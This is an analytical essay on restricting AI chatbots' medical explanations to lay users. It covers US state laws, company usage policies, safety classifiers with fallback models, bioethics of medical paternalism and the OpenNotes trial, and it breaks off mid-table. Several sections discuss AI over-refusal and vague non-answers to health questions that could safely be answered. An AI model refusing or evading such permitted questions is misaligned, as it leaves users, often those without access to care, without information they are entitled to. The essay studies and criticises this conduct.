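# Costs and benefits of restricting lay access to medical explanations by AI

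## How AI health answers are restricted, and for what reasons

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer health questions for tens of millions of people a day. Most are lay users, people with no professional medical training. They often want a medical explanation, which is an account of a symptom, test result, disease, treatment or prognosis. An explanation differs from a prescription, which authorises a treatment, and from a laboratory protocol, which gives the steps of a procedure. Governments and AI companies restrict some health answers from chatbots to protect both the people who ask and everyone else. These restrictions can also harm people who are refused an answer, because they may go without one or find a worse one elsewhere.

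Suppose a woman learns that her father has pancreatic cancer and asks a chatbot how long people with the disease live. A good answer would distinguish tumours that a surgeon can remove from those that have spread, give the median survival for each, and explain that half of patients outlive the median. Four things could keep that answer from her. A law may forbid the company to give it. The company's usage policy, which sets the terms for using its models, may rule it out. The model may decline because its developer trained it to turn down certain kinds of request (a trained refusal). Or the exchange may be blocked by a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and stops those it places in a forbidden category. Some companies then use fallback, passing the blocked request to a less capable model that may still answer it.

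### How many people ask, and what they ask

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about health in a given week, and over 5% of all messages are about health.

Independent surveys of American adults find less use of AI for health information than OpenAI's own polling does. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 adults in May and found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the past year. OpenAI's survey found that three in five adults had used AI for health within three months, which is hard to reconcile with KFF's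 figure for a whole year. KFF's figure is safer to rely on because KFF used a nationally representative sample and doesn't sell a chatbot. A Pew Research Center survey reported by PBS found that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% got it from health care providers.

Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) describes people asking about symptoms and uploading test results. People also ask for help with the health system itself. American users send ChatGPT between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance alone, and they use it to prepare for appointments and to understand a clinician's instructions afterwards. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm. That is only somewhat more than the 63% that would fall outside those hours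 if questions were spread evenly around the clock, although people are asleep for some of that time.

Restrictions may most hurt people who have trouble getting medical care. KFF found that among people who use AI for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Telling users to ask their doctor does little to help those who turned to a chatbot because they could not see one.

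### What the law forbids

No federal statute in the United States governs AI therapy or mental-health chatbots, and the state laws deal mostly with mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six, leaving out Colorado and Maine and adding Utah. The lists differ partly because "ban" covers several kinds of restriction. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Tennessee's law only stops companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and Utah permits mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. Maximum penalties range from $2,500 per violation in Utah to $15,000 in Nevada.

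A second group of laws covers chatbots more generally. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), eleven states enacted twelve chatbot laws in the first part of 2026, several of which take effect only in 2027. Ten require operators to detect expressions of self-harm or suicidal thinking and respond, for instance by referring the user to a crisis line. Six bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health care providers. Legislators in several states also proposed barring chatbots from posing as any kind of licensed health professional, but none of those bills had passed by the summer. California already had such a law, AB 489, which prohibits wording that falsely indicates that an AI system holds a health care licence or that its advice comes from someone who does (DLA Piper, 2025).

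The laws restrict offering therapy and claiming to be a professional, but not general medical explanation, so a chatbot can still tell the woman how long people with pancreatic cancer live. If her father asked for help with the panic attacks he has had since the diagnosis, the answer might come closer to what the laws restrict, at least on a service marketed as therapy.

A pending New York bill, S7263, could apply to her question. As introduced, it would make a chatbot's owner or operator liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine would be no defence. The word "substantive" is hard to apply. A table of survival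 rates is general information, and a human who reads it aloud is not practising medicine. But the woman will probably add her father's age, his scan results and the drugs he is taking, and at some point the answer starts to resemble a consultation. The law firm expects that operators unsure of the boundary might filter health questions tightly or stop answering them. If so, the bill would also suppress a good deal of lawful explanation.

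The bill's sponsors amended it in May 2026. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), defines the covered professions by the articles of state law that license them, beginning with medicine. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and is still pending there, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy, but the governor vetoed it, as The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports. The governor signed AB 1979, which requires clinics and hospitals to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when they use AI, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. That law concerns clinicians' tools rather than explanations to patients.

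| Measure | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI programmed to provide mental health care | In force since July 2025 |
| Utah, HB 452 | Running a mental-health chatbot without disclosing that it is AI; selling what users type | In force since May 2025 |
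| Rhode Island, S 2197 | Much the same as Illinois | In force since June 2026 |
| Vermont | Offering mental health services without a mental health professional, outside approved studies | In force since June 2026 |
| Tennessee, SB 1580 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | In force since July 2026 |
| Maine, LD 2082 | Offering therapy without a licensed professional | In force since July 2026 |
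| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots; therapists' own use of AI | In force since August 2026 |
| California, AB 489 | Falsely implying a health care licence | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 903 | AI in psychotherapy | Vetoed |
| New York, S7263A | Chatbot output that amounts to unlicensed practice | In committee |

Existing licensing law may matter as much as the new statutes. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number. Manatt Health notes that because the state is suing under its Medical Practice Act, it does not have to prove that any patient was harmed. Other regulators have been more permissive, allowing AI to do more than explain. Utah is running a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, with a physician checking each renewal at first. The state's medical board asked it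 to suspend the pilot, but Utah declined. In June UpDoc announced federal clearance for a product that talks to patients and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician.

### What company policies forbid

The companies' own usage policies have caused more confusion than the laws. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reports that a policy OpenAI adopted in October 2025 prohibited using its services for personalised advice in licensed fields such as medicine and law, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* pointed out that ChatGPT still discussed users' health, though many users had concluded that it would stop. A usage policy governs what customers may do with a model, and it changes what the model writes only if the company also trains or filters the model to match.

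OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, removes most of the ambiguity. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice that a human would need a licence to give, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule now applies to anyone who builds an unsupervised medical adviser for other people, so a daughter who asks about her father's cancer does not break it. The policy also forbids implying that the AI holds professional credentials, or automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

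Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats medicine as a high-risk use. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a spokesperson said that diagnosis and patient care "require a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision". Taken literally, this requirement would rule out many ordinary conversations. But the company also said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions, which implies that Claude answers them.

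### Refusal, fallback and the empty answer

Trained refusals of everyday health questions were rare in at least one test. The researcher Nicholas Tiller collected 250 answers from five chatbots in February 2025, and only two were refusals. Both came from Meta AI, which declined to answer questions about the best anabolic steroids for building muscle and about alternatives to chemotherapy. Tiller thought both refusals were reasonable and wanted more of them.

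Classifiers cover a narrower range of subjects but are less precise. The clearest public account is Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable models and divert "a large fraction" of questions in biology that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning that the knowledge has both beneficial and harmful uses. The company's examples are virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. A diverted question goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, with a notice to the user, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad and acknowledges that they block some harmless requests. It updated the biology classifier in August 2026.

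A question about survival falls under none of those headings, but her next question might. How her father's chemotherapy kills cells is loosely a matter of toxicology, and how an experimental treatment uses a virus to attack tumours is a matter of virology. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so an uploaded medical report could in principle trigger a block even if the typed question would not.

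Fallback also does not always produce an answer. The weaker model has its own safety systems, which may block the request again. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation. Companies that build products on Claude must set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops there. The same question could therefore get an answer in Anthropic's app but not in a health app that uses the same model.

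A user who is refused outright at least knows to look elsewhere. With fallback to another model, she gets an answer, perhaps a perfectly good one, and her loss depends on how much the two models differ on her question. A third kind of failure, an uninformative answer, is harder to notice. If she asks how long her father is likely to live with cancer, the chatbot may reply that survival varies, that every patient is different and that his oncologist can advise. All of this is true, but she still doesn't know whether to expect months or years. Researchers who count only explicit refusals will miss such answers, which also belong under over-refusal, the general term for declining a request that the model could safely have answered.

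### Four reasons to restrict

The most common reason for restricting AI health answers is that an answer may be wrong and the user may act on it. In a West Health and Gallup survey reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer, 14% of people who used AI for health said they had skipped a provider they would otherwise have seen. Whether this risk justifies a restriction depends on what the person would have done without the AI. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argued to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. Withholding an answer can also cause harm. In a case that OpenAI chose for its report, a woman in San Francisco told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision, which the family had attributed to fatigue. ChatGPT warned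 of a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital.

An accurate answer may also cause distress. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle about a fear that people will learn they have cancer from a bot rather than a human. Rodman also said that "there are no downsides to better understanding your health". Both remarks can be true if the harm comes from how people get the news and who is with them when they do. The remedy would then be to change when and how people are told, and the case for withholding the facts would be much weaker.

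A user may want the information in order to hurt themselves. OpenAI's policy prohibits facilitating suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and the new state laws on crisis detection address the same danger. But the wording of a question often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks what dose of a common painkiller is fatal may be suicidal, or may be a parent who has just found a toddler with an open bottle and needs an answer quickly.

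Finally, someone may use medical or biological knowledge to harm many other people. Anthropic cites the risk of bioweapons as the reason for its biology safeguards, and OpenAI's policy bans help with chemical and biological weapons. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the AI increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources already allow. Step-by-step help with growing a pathogen might provide a lot of uplift, while a fact printed in every nursing textbook provides almost none.

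Error, distress and self-harm are mainly dangers to the person asking. Withholding information from patients for their own good is medical paternalism, and an adult can object that the risk is theirs to take. That objection does not work against a restriction meant to prevent an epidemic, because the other people at risk never agreed to it. The two categories overlap, since a parent who gets a wrong answer may harm a child, but the distinction affects what a company has to show. A company that blocks the woman's question about her father to spare her feelings has to explain why she should not decide that for herself, while one that blocks it to prevent a biological attack has to show that questions like hers would help an attacker.

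## Arguments for and against medical paternalism

For most of the history of medicine, doctors decided how much a patient should know. The Hippocratic Oath contains no duty to tell patients the truth, and the American Medical Association's code of ethics had no rule on honesty with patients until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*. The association's 1847 code did say that patients should obey their doctors, according to *Liability and the Legal Duty to Inform in Research*. Doctors have since abandoned much of this tradition, and the reasons they gave for following it and for abandoning it are relevant to what a chatbot should tell people.

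### How doctors reversed their practice on cancer

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken surveyed physicians at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago and found that 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. According to CancerNetwork, even the doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy". The surveyed physicians said they had learned from experience not to tell patients, but their answers to other questions suggested that they had already decided because of emotional and personal convictions.

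In 1977, Dennis Novack and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). The comparison with Oken's survey is weakened because the two covered different hospitals and only 38% of Novack's doctors replied. But even if every doctor who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, 37% of the staff would still have preferred to tell, compared with at most 10% in Oken's survey.

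Oken's doctors and those later surveyed by Novack and colleagues both named clinical experience as the main basis for their policy on telling patients they had cancer. Cancer treatment had improved between the two surveys, so telling patients may have become less harmful. Still, a doctor who never tells patients they have cancer cannot observe what happens to patients who know, so that doctor's experience is poor evidence that silence is kinder. Novack and colleagues also found their doctors less willing than Oken's to change their policy in response to research, which is a little worrying even if their policy was better.

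Patients seem to have wanted the truth all along. In 1950, as Time reported, two surgeons questioned 100 people with cancer, and 89 said they preferred to know. But 85 of them knew already, so this is weak evidence about patients whose doctors had not told them. In a national Louis Harris survey in 1982, cited by the health lawyer George Annas, 96% of Americans said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85% said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if their type usually killed within a year. When doctors were asked about a patient with advanced lung cancer, only 13% said they would give a straight statistical prognosis, and another 28% said they would stress that most people live no longer than a year. Doctors were evidently more willing to name the disease than to say how long the patient had to live, which is what the woman who asks a chatbot about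 survival with pancreatic cancer wants to know.

### What counts as paternalism

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to use power over a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, a 1972 essay, points out that this is really two claims. One is that preventing harm to others can justify coercion, which almost nobody disputes. The other is that a person's own good never can. Dworkin reconstructs Mill's argument for the second claim roughly as follows:

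1. Restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it has to justify it.
2. The conduct in question affects only the person who chooses it, so protecting others is no justification.
3. That leaves the person's own good as the only possible justification.
4. Compulsion either fails to advance that good or does more harm than it prevents.
5. So the person's own good is never enough.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 4, a factual claim that is sometimes false. Dworkin's counterexamples include making people wear seat belts and stopping them from taking heroin. Mill supported the step by saying that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. In medicine this is half true, because patients know more about their own lives but doctors usually know more about the disease. Mill also argued that choosing for oneself is part of being a person, so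 it has value even when the choice is poor. Someone who accepts this can oppose withholding a diagnosis even when the patient would be happier not knowing.

Dworkin's later definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y if X's act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented, and X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's interests or values. A doctor who hides a tumour from a patient to spare the patient's feelings meets all three.

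Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice may not be voluntary or informed, and respects the choice once it is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a broken bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, only a hard paternalist may continue to restrain him.

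Soft paternalism is hard to use as a justification for withholding medical facts. Soft paternalists worry that people are choosing in ignorance, and the natural remedy is to tell them more. Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, takes a similar position on treatment decisions, arguing that doctors may limit a patient's right to decide only if the patient lacks competence or threatens others.

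Suicide is the main exception. The Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention No Simple Path* (2025) explains that it looks like the clearest case for interference because the person may be acting on impulse, or be too depressed to appreciate reasons for living. People who know that they could become depressed might well agree in advance to a short intervention. That supports having a chatbot ask what is going on before it tells someone the fatal dose of a painkiller, but not having it refuse to explain how antidepressants work.

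### The case for withholding, and Buchanan's objection

The traditional medical argument for silence appeals to the duty to do no harm:

1. A doctor has a duty to prevent or minimise harm to the patient.
2. Telling this patient the diagnosis would do serious harm, such as deep depression or suicide.
3. So the doctor may withhold it.

Allen Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, objected that even if the news would do serious harm, withholding it might do more. The second premise must therefore be that telling the patient would be worse on balance, which a doctor can rarely know. The doctor would have to predict how this patient will take the news, then compare that with all the consequences of withholding it, including unsettled affairs, treatments chosen on false assumptions, relatives having to keep up a pretence, and the patient's discovery of the deception if it fails. According to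 study notes published as Knowt's *Goldman*, this judgement would take both psychiatric expertise and intimate knowledge of the patient. Few surgeons have that expertise, and hospital doctors often don't know their patients that well.

Buchanan's objection doesn't apply to a doctor who really does know that disclosure would harm a patient. The philosopher Alan Goldman therefore attacked a different premise. He granted that disclosure sometimes damages health, but denied that this settles the matter, because the argument for withholding information assumes that patients put health and long life above everything else, and many don't. A man with a year to live may want to know his prognosis so that he can spend the time finishing a book, even if knowing makes him miserable and shortens his life slightly. Buchanan's objection is more useful for policy because it can be tested against evidence.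 For instance, researchers could check doctors' predictions that reading their own notes would harm patients.

Defenders of withholding medical information probably have the strongest case if they give up the general policy and defend only a few exceptions. Dworkin has defended some medical lies even to competent patients, and *An “ethics of strangers”?* gives two of the proposed examples: postponing the truth until the person is readier to hear it, and sparing someone a harsh truth that could make no positive difference. A doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he actually drowned slowly, is an example of the second. None of her decisions depend on the truth, so the usual objection, that she needs it to plan her life, has little force. Prognosis is different, because people use it to decide about chemotherapy, work and where to spend the next few months.

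*Honesty in Medicine* adds an argument for caution when a patient is depressed, irrational and suicidal, and notes that telling the truth coldly and crudely can do as much harm as coldly withholding it. Gardner, in *Two cheers for medical paternalism*, defends an even milder form of paternalism, in which good physicians mostly spare patients irrelevant detail and sometimes press through their denial. All three defences rely on someone who knows the patient and can choose when to speak. Any doctor who discloses a risk also influences the patient's choice through the wording, because people are more likely to accept an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die.

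In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Thaddeus Pope goes further than these writers and defends overriding even a voluntary choice if seven conditions are met. These include strong evidence, a significant harm, a good chance that the interference will work, and the lack of any less restrictive way to prevent the harm. Hiding a diagnosis to prevent distress usually fails the last of these, because the doctor could tell the patient gently and then follow up.

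### The right not to know

Some patients do not want the information, and bioethicists often describe this as a right not to know. The right belongs to the patient, so it supports withholding only at the patient's request. Silence is not paternalistic in that case, because the patient has consented and Dworkin's second condition is not met. That consent is missing when a doctor only guesses that the patient would rather not know.

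A doctor who guesses whether a patient wants medical information can be wrong in either direction. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that Korean-American and Mexican-American subjects were more likely than African-American and European-American subjects to think that the family should make medical decisions. It recommended asking patients whether they want to receive the information themselves or leave it to their families, since inferring the answer from ethnicity would still be a presumption. Course notes from Stanford University describe a similar proposal by the philosopher Benjamin Freedman, called "offering truth", in which the doctor offers the information and the patient decides how much of it to hear.

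Someone who types "how long do people live with pancreatic cancer?" wants to know, so the right not to know cannot justify a restriction on answering. That right does count against volunteering information. If a father with cancer asks a chatbot only how to manage nausea after chemotherapy, a good answer need not open with his chances of surviving the year. His wish not to know would not bind his daughter, though, who can learn the general figures without telling him. Genetic results are harder, since one person's result can reveal a relative's risk. They were also central to American regulators' dispute with the testing company 23andMe over selling health reports directly to consumers.

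### What the courts allow doctors to withhold

Courts addressed medical paternalism in lawsuits over undisclosed risks. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a 19-year-old clerk ended up partly paralysed after back surgery. His surgeon had not mentioned the roughly 1% risk of paralysis. The D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know when deciding on treatment. It called the choice "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" (quoted in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Canterbury v Spence*).

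British law changed much later. Under the *Sidaway* decision of the mid-1980s, a patient could not sue over an undisclosed risk if other reasonable doctors would also have withheld it, so the profession set its own standard, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court reverses informed consent ruling* (2015) explains. The UK Supreme Court (2015) replaced that standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. A doctor had not told Nadine Montgomery, who was pregnant, of a 9–10% risk of a serious complication in a vaginal birth, and the complication occurred. According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor withheld the risk because most women who heard of it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests.

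Doctors must now take reasonable care to disclose "material" risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The UK Supreme Court added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, and that the doctor has to talk with the patient to find out what matters to her. A singer, for example, may care far more than another patient about a one-in-a-thousand risk to the voice.

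Both courts kept a narrow exception, therapeutic privilege, for cases in which the disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient. *Canterbury* ruled out using it merely because the truth might lead the patient to refuse treatment the doctor thinks necessary, and the *Montgomery* court warned doctors not to abuse it. Neither these rulings nor later cases have made clear how serious the harm must be. *Montgomery* left "serious detriment" undefined, and *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, a commentary on a later Singapore ruling, repeats other scholars' finding that no court had yet accepted the privilege as a defence.

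Therapeutic privilege still has supporters. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* (2026) proposes writing a limited version into Chinese law, where the Civil Code already refers to information that is "inappropriate to explain". A doctor could withhold information only to prevent a serious, concrete and foreseeable harm from the disclosure itself. Even then, the doctor could never conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks for it, and most questions to chatbots are similarly direct.

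### Which premises apply to a chatbot

These duties bind doctors who are treating patients and don't oblige an AI company to answer anyone. It is unclear whether a company's refusal is even paternalism on Dworkin's definition. His clear cases of interference include withholding information "that the person has a right to have". A patient has a right to her own biopsy result, but it is doubtful that she has a right to OpenAI's or Anthropic's explanation of it. A law forbidding every company to explain it would interfere with her more clearly. Buchanan's definition is wider and covers interference with a person's "freedom of information". Whether a refusal counts as paternalism may not matter much here, because a company that refuses for the user's own good relies on the same premise as a doctor who withholds information for the patient's good, which is that the person is better off without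 it. That premise has to be true for either of them to be justified.

A chatbot is generally in a worse position than a doctor to judge how medical information will affect someone. It has not examined the user and may know nothing about her beyond one typed sentence. *An “ethics of strangers”?* contrasts deciding for a patient one knows with deciding for a stranger, and calls withholding from a stranger an educated guess. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* adds that clinicians can judge a patient's medical interests without knowing the patient's life and values. Buchanan doubted that hospital doctors could forecast the effect of bad news. That doubt is stronger for a system that cannot see the user's face and may not know whether she is the patient, a relative or a student.

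The lack of a continuing duty of care has more mixed effects. A doctor who postpones bad news can give it at a later appointment. When a chatbot refuses to answer, usually nobody has arranged a later conversation, so the refusal cannot be defended as postponement. But a doctor who gives bad news can also stay with the patient, notice misunderstandings, and phone the next day. A chatbot can do little of this, which is a good reason for it to answer carefully and suggest whom to talk to, but a weak reason for it to refuse, because a user who gets no answer is just as alone.

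Then there is scale. A doctor decides about one patient, while a company's rule applies to everyone who asks a similar question. Suppose a fraction *p* of those users would suffer a harm of size *H* from the answer, and the rest would each gain a benefit *B*. Withholding it makes the users better off as a group only if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one user in a thousand would come to harm, withholding is justified only if that harm is more than 999 times as large as the benefit to each of the others. A method of suicide could meet that test, since the harm is a death and most other users gain little from the details, but a table of cancer survival rates almost certainly could not. The formula also overstates the case for withholding, because it leaves out the possibility that people who get no answer will find one elsewhere. *B* should arguably include the value of deciding for oneself, which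 is hard to quantify.

A company with millions of conversations could study what happens after different kinds of answer, and might estimate the average effect far better than any doctor could from memory. Buchanan's objection would be somewhat weaker against a general rule based on this research, but just as strong against a judgement about one person.

When doctors invoke therapeutic privilege, they withhold facts that the patient cannot easily get elsewhere, such as the result of a scan. Most chatbot answers consist of general knowledge, such as survival rates and drug side effects, which is also available in textbooks and on hospital websites. A chatbot's refusal therefore both deprives the user of less and protects her less. The loss falls mainly on people who cannot find or understand those other sources, and who often could not get an appointment either. The difference is smaller when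 a user uploads her own pathology report and asks what it means, because the answer is then about her.

Recent work in bioethics offers support for both sides. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that people rarely make decisions alone and that a language model can serve as "scaffolding" that helps them understand a choice and apply their own values to it. They note that patients often hold back questions they consider trivial because they don't want to waste the doctor's time, which is a good argument for letting AI answer them. But their proposal uses a clinically validated application and has a physician speak to the patient before and after the AI does, so it lends less support to an unsupervised chatbot. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* (2025) is more restrictive. It accepts chatbots that answer factual medical questions, provided that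 they don't imitate human sympathy and never replace clinicians. Even this position allows medical explanations that a blanket refusal would block.

In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) warns that AI systems can undermine a person's understanding by giving false or biased answers, and that blocking access to certain choices can be hard paternalism. Hofmann also suggests a softer alternative, in which the system checks that a person has understood the key facts before making a decision. If a user asks about prognosis, for example, the system could give the median survival and then check that the user knows half of patients live longer. This addresses the risk of misunderstanding without withholding the answer.

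A company that withholds something should at least admit it, because an open refusal is more honest than an uninformative answer, even if it is more frustrating. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* describes a patient who is told that his follow-up X-ray is to check that his pneumonia has cleared, but not that it also looks for cancer. Nobody lied to him, but he has a false belief about why he needs the X-ray. An uninformative chatbot answer can mislead in the same way if the user concludes that nothing more definite is known.

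### Restrictions that protect other people

None of these objections rules out restricting help with making a pathogen. Such a restriction protects people other than the user, so it fails Dworkin's third condition and is not paternalism. It rests on the part of Mill's principle that almost everyone accepts, that a person's liberty may be restricted to prevent harm to others.

Restricting one person to protect another can still be paternalistic. Dworkin compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. Both restrict manufacturers, but smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, while people downwind of a factory have no such choice. Dworkin calls the cigarette ban "impure" paternalism because it restricts one group to protect another from its own choices, and he puts professional licensing in the same class. New York's pending bill on chatbots that practise a licensed profession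 also fits this class, since it would restrict companies to protect users who chose to ask. Anthropic's biology classifiers, which the company justifies by the danger of bioweapons, are more like the pollution ban.

To justify a restriction against bioweapons, the company must show that the blocked answers would help an attacker, that blocking them would reduce the danger, and that a narrower block would not work nearly as well. The user's distress and her right to take risks are irrelevant to this case. Her loss still counts, because she gives up an answer to protect strangers and did nothing to deserve losing it.

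A patient might accept having her virology questions screened, even if she would rather have only other people's screened. Dworkin describes rules that serve everyone's interests as long as everyone keeps them, even though each person would gain by being the exception. If she cannot be the exception, she may reasonably prefer a screen for all to no screen, provided that it catches dangerous requests and seldom stops ones like hers. A classifier that blocks thousands of patients for every attacker it hinders would be much harder to defend to her as serving her interests.

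Appeals to third-party interests can also disguise paternalism. Rhode Island's highest court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because injured riders might end up living at public expense, reasoning that Dworkin considered very dubious. Almost any risk a person takes with her own health affects someone else, so this argument would turn every paternalistic rule into a public safety measure. Hofmann raises the further possibility that an AI system restricts people in its developer's interest. A company may refuse health questions because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, in which case the refusal is not meant to benefit the user or the public. A refusal that mentions only "safety" could have any of these motives, so a company that wants users to accept it would have to say whom the restriction protects and from what.

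## Studies of patients reading their doctors' notes

Buchanan doubted that doctors could predict how bad news would affect their patients. For a long time this was hard to check, because few patients saw their doctors' notes. Record access later let patients read their own notes and test results, usually online. Researchers could then ask doctors how reading the notes would affect patients, give patients access, and ask them about the effects.

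A visit note is a clinician's account of an appointment, including the symptoms, the examination, the possible diagnoses and the plan. Clinicians write notes for themselves, their colleagues and billing, so they are often full of abbreviations and guesses. If reading medical information on their own does patients serious harm, that harm is likely to appear among patients who read their notes.

### The OpenNotes trial

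*Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known test, the OpenNotes trial. It ran at three American sites: a Boston teaching hospital, the mainly rural Geisinger Health System in Pennsylvania, and Harborview, a Seattle hospital that treats many poor patients. For about a year, patients could read their primary care doctors' notes online and got an email when a new one was ready. The 105 doctors who finished the trial had 13,564 patients with at least one note to read. The researchers surveyed doctors and patients before and after the trial, and used computer logs to see who opened notes and how many messages patients sent.

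In all, 11,155 patients (82%) opened at least one note. The paper originally reported 90%, but this was corrected because of an overcount at Geisinger. The share was 84% in Boston and 82% at Geisinger, but only 47% at Harborview, where patients were new to the online portal and many had no computer. Just 253 of the patients with notes were at Harborview, so the results mostly describe experienced portal users in Boston and Pennsylvania.

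Of the patients who opened a note, 5,219 answered the final survey. Depending on the site, 77–87% said reading notes made them feel more in control of their care, and 60–78% of those on medication said they were better at taking it as prescribed. Only 1–8% said the notes confused, worried or offended them. Between 20% and 42% had shared a note with someone else, usually a relative. About 99% wanted to keep access to their notes.

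Patients in Boston and at Geisinger sent their doctors about as many messages during the trial as in the year before. Harborview's portal had no messaging. Delbanco and colleagues suggest that for each patient whose note raised a question, another may have found an answer in theirs. The steady message count is probably the most reassuring result in the trial, since it comes from logs and doesn't depend on who filled in a survey. If notes had alarmed a large share of readers, many of them would presumably have written to their doctors. The logs can't rule out a few badly upset patients, or people who worried without telling anyone.

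The survey results are weaker evidence, because fewer than half of the readers answered. If 8% of those who answered were worried, the top of the reported range, and worry was three times as common among those who didn't answer, then about one reader in six was worried. That is well above the published figure, but still a minority.

The claimed benefits are more doubtful than the low rate of harm. The trial had no randomised control group, and Delbanco and colleagues acknowledge that patients tend to agree with positive statements such as "I take better care of myself". The medication result looks especially weak. *Association of Patients Reading Clinical Notes With Perception of Medication Adherence* reports a 2017 survey at the same three health systems, in which only 14% of patients without a mental health diagnosis said that notes made them more likely to take their medicines. The two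 surveys covered different patients and may have worded the question differently, but a fall from at least 60% to 14% suggests that neither figure is a good measure of how many pills people took. Delbanco and colleagues do cite an earlier randomised trial in heart failure that also found better adherence.

Privacy was the most common complaint, with 26–36% of readers concerned about it. In *Online Access to Doctors' Notes*, Vodicka, Mejilla and colleagues (2013) found that the share of patients with privacy concerns rose from 33% to 37% among the 3,874 who answered both surveys. They concluded that these concerns did not deter people from reading. But 99% of their sample had read their notes, so there were too few non-readers to test this, and the people most worried about privacy may never have joined a portal.

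### What doctors had predicted

Before the trial, 50–58% of participating doctors and 88–92% of doctors who declined to take part expected open notes to make patients worry more. Only 12–16% of patients expected this. Doctors also predicted how open notes would affect their own work, and those who took part later reported what had happened.

| Prediction | Doctors who declined | Participants, before | Reports afterwards |
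|---|---|---|---|
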